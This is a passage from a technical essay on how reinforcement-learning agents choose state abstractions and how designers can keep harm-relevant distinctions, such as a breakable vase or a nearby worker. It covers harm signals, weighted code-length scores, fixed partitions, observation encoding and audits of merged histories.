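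They also prove an upper limit on the reward lost in the new task. One part of it comes from merging histories that differ, and shrinks as the number of states grows. Another part comes from states that the agent rarely or never visited in training, and grows with the number of states when training time is fixed. An intermediate number of states is therefore best.

In this kind of transfer, the starting position changes but the reward stays the same. Good results are evidence that the map works over longer distances, but they don't show whether it contains the information a corrected reward would depend on.

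Mustakim and Lehnert also weight each error by how often the agent visits the situation, so errors about rare hazards count for little. Misjudging the reward by 100 points in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 steps counts as much as misjudging it by 0.001 points everywhere. This weighting allows their maps to be so small, but it also makes the map depend on the agent's behavior. In one of their examples, an agent that always walks away from the goal never sees any reward, and a map with a single state fits its experience perfectly. The failed T-Maze runs had the same problem.

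### Neural networks trained on reward

In many modern agents, a neural network called an encoder turns observations into a list of numbers that serves as the state. Training adjusts this network gradually instead of selecting a map from a list of candidates. Two designs resemble the criteria in earlier sections. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, trains its internal states to predict rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not to reproduce what it observes. Bisimulation encoders learn a distance between situations, defined as the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted distance between the situations that follow.

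A short calculation shows how such a distance treats an unrewarded hazard. Take two rooms that are identical except that the vase is intact in one and broken in the other, and suppose that no reward ever depends on the vase. If the robot takes any action that leaves the vase as it is, the rewards are equal and the next two situations again differ only in the vase. The distance d must therefore satisfy

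d = 0 + γd

With γ below 1, the only solution is d = 0. If the robot breaks the intact vase, the two rooms become identical, so the distance is again zero. A perfectly trained encoder of this kind therefore gives both rooms the same state. It also merges rooms that differ only in the flicker of a background television, which is why researchers find the method attractive.

MuZero's training is less strict than Hutter's criterion, which penalizes every additional state. A neural network may be able to carry extra information without any explicit penalty. The two rooms have the same rewards, values and best actions, so these targets do not force the network to separate the rooms or to merge them. The parts of the network that detect the edges of a box may also respond to a vase, and the network can retain the difference as a by-product. The calculations for Cost therefore show only which information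 the training does not reward a network for keeping, not which information a particular network has lost.

Researchers can look for such leftovers by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a variable from the network's internal state. If the probe can distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, the information is there, although the agent may not use it and further training may erase it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

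A more practical test is to freeze the encoder, start penalising broken vases, and train only the part of the agent that chooses actions. If the agent learns to protect the vase, the frozen states contained enough information to do so. Freezing the encoder is essential because it could otherwise learn to represent the vase from the new rewards, even if it had previously left the vase out.

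## Changing the selection so that named distinctions survive

A neural network may retain an unrewarded distinction as a by-product, but a designer who needs the agent's states to keep it can't rely on that. The obvious first step is to change the reward, but the designer can also change the score, the set of candidate maps or the checks that follow selection.

### Putting the variable in the reward

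Making the reward depend on a variable can shorten the reward code for maps that keep the variable, but the saving may be smaller than the increase in the state code. Suppose a person is in the room on half of all steps, at random, and a cleaning robot loses a point whenever it drives fast while the person is there. The robot has chosen its speed at random so far. Under a map that ignores the person, the penalty is as unpredictable as a coin flip on fast steps and never occurs on slow ones. Recording the person therefore saves half a bit per step in the reward code but adds a full bit per step to the state code. Minimizing Cost still favors the map that ignores the person, and raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes no difference because Hutter's basic code ignores the size of rewards.

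If the person comes or goes only once in a hundred steps, recording their presence adds just 0.081 bits per step, and minimizing Cost keeps it in the state. Minimizing the value-based cost can keep it even when the person comes and goes at random. With γ = 0 and a complexity penalty of ½ log n per table entry, this happens after about 110 steps if harm lowers the reward by one point, and almost at once if harm lowers it by ten. A designer who adds a penalty for harm to the reward should therefore use a score that takes the size of rewards into account.

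The designer also has to decide how much the harm counts. In the epidemic experiments by Yang-Zhao and colleagues, the agent lost λ points for each positive test. With λ = 1, a positive test counted as much as quarantining one person or vaccinating two. The agent was more inclined to do nothing at this setting than with λ = 10, when it tried much harder to end the epidemic.

The tenfold increase hardly affected what the agent could tell apart. With the weaker vaccine, the method kept 15 features about the rate of positive tests or its change, whichever value of λ was used. With the stronger vaccine, it kept 12 under the higher value and 14 under the lower one. Each setting had only one selection, but these results are what one would expect from a method that uses the probability of each reward and not its size.

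### Predicting harm separately

Some designers will not want the agent to trade harm against deliveries at all. They can leave the reward unchanged and supply a second number c, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which the map must also help to predict. The code length of c given the states and actions is then added to Hutter's score.

Separate harm signals are already common in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes methods that give a harm score to collisions, excessive force and entry into forbidden areas, and limit the expected total score per episode. It distinguishes these limits from conditions that must hold at every step. A limit of 0.01 expected collisions per episode still allows a collision in one in a hundred episodes.

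Theorem 29, the consistency result for ICost with side information, applies to any sequence with finitely many possible values, so the designer can apply it to the pair (r, c). Under the theorem's assumptions, ICost then eventually selects only maps that model rewards and harms optimally in the long run.

This still doesn't ensure that the agent's state records what it needs to avoid harm. Suppose a fair coin flip decides before each trip which of two warehouse aisles a worker is in. The delivery robot can see the worker, has chosen its aisles at random, and gets c = 1 whenever it picks the occupied aisle. This is the task with the two buttons and the light, with collisions in place of wrong presses. After 1,024 trips, Cost is therefore 35 bits lower when the state leaves out the worker's aisle, and ICost is 20 bits lower. As with the light, this is consistent with the theorem, although a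 robot whose state recorded the worker's aisle could avoid every collision.

If the worker stays in the same aisle nine times out of ten, both scores keep the worker, just as they would keep the light. Under ICost, past collisions then help predict later ones, which saves about 544 bits over 1,024 trips.

The designer can go further and use the variable itself as the signal, so that c = z. The code must then include z whether or not the state does. Repeating the earlier calculation for Cost gives

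change per step = −I(s′,r′,z′; z|s,a)

This is never positive, so in the long run Cost keeps z if z's current value helps to predict anything about the next step, including z's next value. Suppose a vase is intact for the first half of the 1,024 steps in the two-bit example and broken for the second half. If the state omits the vase, the signal takes about 1,024 bits to encode. Recording the vase takes about 220 bits in all, so Cost now keeps it.

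Using the variable itself also avoids a problem with accident signals. A robot that has never hit anyone has c = 0 throughout its history, so there is nothing to predict, but it may have seen people thousands of times. The selection still drops the distinction if people appear and vanish at random, because a person's presence now doesn't help predict the next step.

### Giving state bits less weight

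The signal light and the randomly placed worker drop out because each takes as many bits to record as it saves. The weighted score of Nguyen and colleagues breaks this tie:

Cost(Φ) = α × CL(states | actions) + (1 − α) × CL(rewards | states, actions)

A second factor, β, multiplies the bits for the frequencies in both codes. With α = ½ and β = 1, the formula ranks maps as Hutter's does, apart from Hutter's penalty for complicated maps. Nguyen and colleagues set both factors to 0.1 in all their experiments, without fine-tuning. They introduced α to make good maps stand out more clearly from bad ones, which speeds up the search.

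With a weight of 0.1 on states and 0.9 on rewards, and with β left at 1, the scores for the light after 1,024 random presses are:

- light recorded: 0.1 × 1,040 + 0.9 × 28 = 129 bits
- one state: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1,033 = 930 bits

So the weighted score favors keeping the light by a wide margin. If the designer gives the code for collisions the same weight as the code for rewards, the numbers for the warehouse worker are identical. Combining a harm signal with a low weight on states can therefore preserve a distinction that would be lost with the harm signal alone.

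The weights do not help if every press in the history was correct. The one-state map then scores 8 bits, and the map with the light scores 118 bits.

Nguyen and colleagues state that α and β no longer matter once there is enough data. This is true of β, because the number of bits for frequencies grows only with log n. But the light is a counterexample for α, because the score drops the light at α = ½ however long the history becomes, but keeps it at α = 0.1.

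A weight of 0.1 is also too high for some useful variables. The table shows the effect of this weight on several earlier examples, in bits per step and without accounting for frequencies.

| Variable | Weighted bits added to the state code | Weighted bits saved in the reward code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal light | 0.10 | 0.90 | kept |
| Door that changes once in 100 steps | 0.008 | 0.044 | kept |
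| Parcel label with 16 values | 0.40 | 0.30 | dropped |
| Switch in the counterexample of Yang-Zhao and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.031 | dropped |
| Person who comes and goes at random, unrewarded | 0.10 | 0 | dropped |

The weight on the state code would have to fall below about 0.067 to keep the switch. Yang-Zhao and colleagues set this weight to zero, but they regard the state code as a way of keeping the resulting model easy to learn, so a designer who removes it loses that benefit.

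### Fixing part of the partition by hand

A more reliable method is to build the distinction into every allowed map, so that keeping it doesn't depend on the score. The designer writes a function g that reads the named variable from the history h, and allows only maps whose states are pairs (g(h), Φ(h)). The search can still split and merge states, but it cannot merge histories with different values of g. The distinction therefore survives whatever the data are, even if nothing bad has ever happened.

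Keeping the named distinctions makes the model larger. A map with 20 states and four actions has 1,520 free transition frequencies. Adding three yes-or-no variables can increase this to 160 states and 101,760 free frequencies, which leaves each state-action pair with an eighth as many visits on average.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, work out what such choices cost in reward. They consider K episodes of H steps, or T = HK steps in total, with X abstract states and A actions. For a standard optimistic learning algorithm, the regret is at most of the order

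εK + H√(XAT)

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less in long runs. The second term is the price of learning. Eight times as many states make it about 2.8 times as large, and the agent needs eight times as many episodes to bring this part of its average loss down to the same level. Kandemir and Çelikok also prove a lower bound, which shows that in the worst case no agent acting through an abstraction avoids a loss that grows with √X.

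The first term is the price of coarse states, and further learning does not reduce it per episode. It depends on the representation scale

ε = H × η_R + ½H² × η_P

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between two merged situations and η_P is the largest difference in their probabilities for the next abstract state, added up over all those states. With episodes of ten steps, η_R = 0.01 and η_P = 0.02, this gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 points per episode, out of a possible ten. Small differences in where actions lead therefore do much more damage here than small differences in immediate reward.

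By this measure, an intact vase and a broken one that lead to the same rewards can share a state with ε = 0, and keeping them apart only slows learning. But the designer can replace the reward with a harm signal. The same argument then shows that ε limits the error in the abstract model's harm predictions for any policy based on its states. If the map merges an empty aisle with an occupied one, the difference in immediate harm is 1. Over ten trips ε is at least 10, so the bound does not rule out a completely wrong prediction. The designer can use this bound to test whether a hand-made partition is fine enough.

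Specifying only whether the vase is intact or broken will often fail this test. For an exact abstraction, a theorem in Li requires merged situations to have the same present cost, the same final cost and the same probability of reaching each block. A partition into "intact" and "broken" merges a vase in the middle of a table with one at the edge. The one at the edge is more likely to break if the robot bumps the table, so the designer also has to include the vase's position.

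The function g also depends on detectors that make mistakes. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) study agents whose states consist of yes-or-no concepts from a list that people have named. If a detector is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two situations that differ in the concept get different readings with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They also prove that if the errors fall in the worst places, even nearly perfect detectors can give the same readings to the two situations whose action values differ most. However, people can correct a wrong reading while such an agent is running if the concept is in its state.

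The method picks a limited number of concepts by how well they separate situations with different action values, so it does not favor a concept that has no effect on reward. A designer could force such a concept in, but one of the paper's examples shows that this can lower the agent's score. An agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns a point at positions 1 and 3. If it may use only one concept, it scores 9.5 when the concept is whether its position is even and 9.1 when the concept is whether its position is a multiple of three. If somebody is asleep at position 3, the designer could require the second concept and lose 0.4 points, or allow the agent both.

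A fixed partition can also support proofs of safety. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) considers controllers that take the same action everywhere within each box-shaped cell. Given a set of unsafe situations, the aim is to repair the controller until a verifier can certify that it is safe. Certification gives much stronger assurance than a low average number of accidents. But each cell needs one action that is safe throughout it, and a coarse cell may have none. The designer also has to define the unsafe set using the variables that divide the cells, so if those are only the robot's position and speed, the set can't specify a broken vase.

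### Encoding the observations as well

All the changes so far concern variables that somebody has thought of. A designer who doesn't know which variables will matter could require the map to predict everything the agent observes. Hutter and Sunehag call this the obvious approach to side information, where the side information is modelled together with the sequence of interest and only the predictions for that sequence are used. Joint modelling already happens with injective maps, and for other maps the designer can add the code length of the observations given the states and actions.

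Each observation then takes bits to encode whether or not the state records it. As with a variable that serves as its own harm signal, recording z changes the code length per step by −I(s′,r′,o′; z|s,a), where o′ is the next observation. Given enough data, the score therefore keeps z if it helps predict any future observation or reward. In the warehouse, a collision would show up as a jolt in the camera image. The worker's position and the robot's choice of aisle predict the jolt, so the score keeps the worker's position even though nobody has defined a collision.

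The drawback, according to Hutter and Sunehag, can be an "unnecessarily complicated state representation". Suppose the robot's camera also shows ten patches of sky, each cloudy half the time and each changing once in a hundred steps. Recording a patch saves 0.92 bits per step, but recording all ten would increase the number of states in the two-bit example from four to 4,096. The tenth patch alone needs about 12.6 million additional transition frequencies, so recording it gives a net saving in bits only after about 100 million steps. Treating the patches as separate features in a dynamic Bayesian network would require far fewer frequencies, but the state would still include all ten patches.

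Until the agent has that much data, it may leave the patches out of the state in favor of things that save more bits. For example, recording a person who is in view 1% of the time and stays for ten steps on average saves only 0.065 bits per step, a fourteenth of what recording a cloud saves. With limited data, the agent is therefore likely to track the weather before it tracks people.

Kandemir and Çelikok compare three targets for choosing an abstraction while learning, in a setting where one candidate is correct. They prove that predicting observations is a sound way to score the candidates. But if the agent also explores to learn more about its observations, it can prefer a worse action because that action produces many different observations. Its regret then grows linearly with the number of episodes, as long as there are enough new observations.

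Selection works less well if the candidates have to predict only their own labels. A coarse abstraction that merges two situations with different best actions may predict its labels better than the correct abstraction predicts its own, and the mistake can't be detected from those labels. Hutter's state code has a similar weakness, since the one-state map predicts its own next state perfectly. Scoring the candidates by value avoids both problems, with regret that grows only with √T, but value doesn't account for the bystander.

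### Auditing merged histories

However the designer selects the map, it makes sense to check the result. If the agent has kept its raw history, the designer can search it for pairs of histories that have the same state but differ in a named variable, such as a full aisle and an empty one. Most such pairs will be harmless, because the same action is right in both cases. Li and Shen provide a way to find the ones that matter. Applied to a feature map, it works as follows:

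1. Take a sample of histories and rate the loss from each available action after each history, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Group the histories by abstract state.
3. In each group, find the single action with the lowest average loss.
4. Compare the overall average loss from these actions with the loss from choosing the best action for each history separately.

Li and Shen call this difference the information gap. It is zero only if every group has an action that is best for all its members. They separate it from the loss due to a restricted set of decision rules and the loss due to imperfect training. In one test on the language model Qwen2.5, with 16 internal features as input, the information gap was 0.060, the loss from restricted rules was 0.047, and the loss from imperfect training, the only part that better training could have removed, was 0.022.

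Checking pairs is not always enough. In the following example, each row is a history and all three share a state.

| | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| History 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| History 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For any two of the three histories, some action causes no loss, but no action does so for all three. The agent does best by choosing at random, with an expected loss of ⅓ for each history. Li and Shen prove that with m actions, any conflict contains a conflict among at most m histories. With three actions, the designer therefore has to check triples as well as pairs. A state with 100 histories has 161,700 triples and 4,950 pairs. It is unclear how often such conflicts arise in practice, because the one candidate Li and Shen found in natural language did not hold up in repeated tests.

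An average can also hide a rare danger. Suppose a worker is in the right aisle in 99% of the histories in a state and in the left aisle in the other 1%, and that choosing the occupied aisle gives a loss of 1. Always going left has an average loss of 0.01. But the smallest expected loss that the agent can guarantee in both cases is 0.5, by choosing an aisle at random. Li and Shen prove that this guaranteed loss equals the information gap under the least favourable mix of the histories, so it also shows how large the gap could become if workers were in the left aisle more often.

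Repairing the map need not take many states. For the 96 cases with human ratings, Li and Shen calculate that three labels are enough to give every case a best action, since each label only has to indicate which of the three actions to take. Two on/off features can produce four different readings, but they still left a gap of about 0.11 because they grouped the wrong cases together. The three labels work only for those ratings, and a different harm might require different groups.

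An audit requires storage and ratings, and it can intrude on people's privacy. Yang-Zhao and colleagues name privacy as a key concern for any real use of their method, and a raw record of who was in which room raises it too. An audit also covers only histories that occurred. As Li and Shen point out, a gap of zero on the recorded cases guarantees nothing about new ones.

### Who has to name the variable

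All these methods except encoding the observations require somebody to name the variable or supply a signal for it. That signal may be a poor substitute for what people care about, as positive tests were for infections in the epidemic experiments. In the study by Li and Shen, automatic and human ratings of the same responses had a rank correlation of only 0.379 and favoured the same action in about half of the cases. A designer who used the automatic ratings as a harm signal would protect rather different distinctions from those the human raters would choose.

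Some harms are also hard to express as a signal. *Physical AI* mentions chemicals that are unsafe to mix and permissions that apply only during maintenance, and describes extending safety guarantees beyond collisions and force as an open challenge.

Encoding the observations only partly solves this problem. It removes the need to name the worker or the vase, but someone still has to choose the sensors, and a variable is kept only if it helps predict something they detect. If all later observations would be the same whether a painting is the original or a forgery, even a complete model of the observations need not record which one is on the wall. And when the state grows too large, the designer has to decide which details the agent may ignore, which again requires a judgement about what matters.

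Preparing an agent for every possible goal can also increase its regret. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that receive a new goal before each episode. If an adversary picks the goals after seeing the agent's data, then on some constructed problems with S states every agent has about S^¼ times as much regret as with a fixed goal, and agents that learn nothing from past goals have about √S times as much. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100. On the same problems, goals that the adversary fixes before the first episode add nothing to the regret, even if the agent does not know them in advance. Planning for harms that nobody chose in response to the agent's errors therefore adds much less regret than guarding against every goal an opponent could devise.
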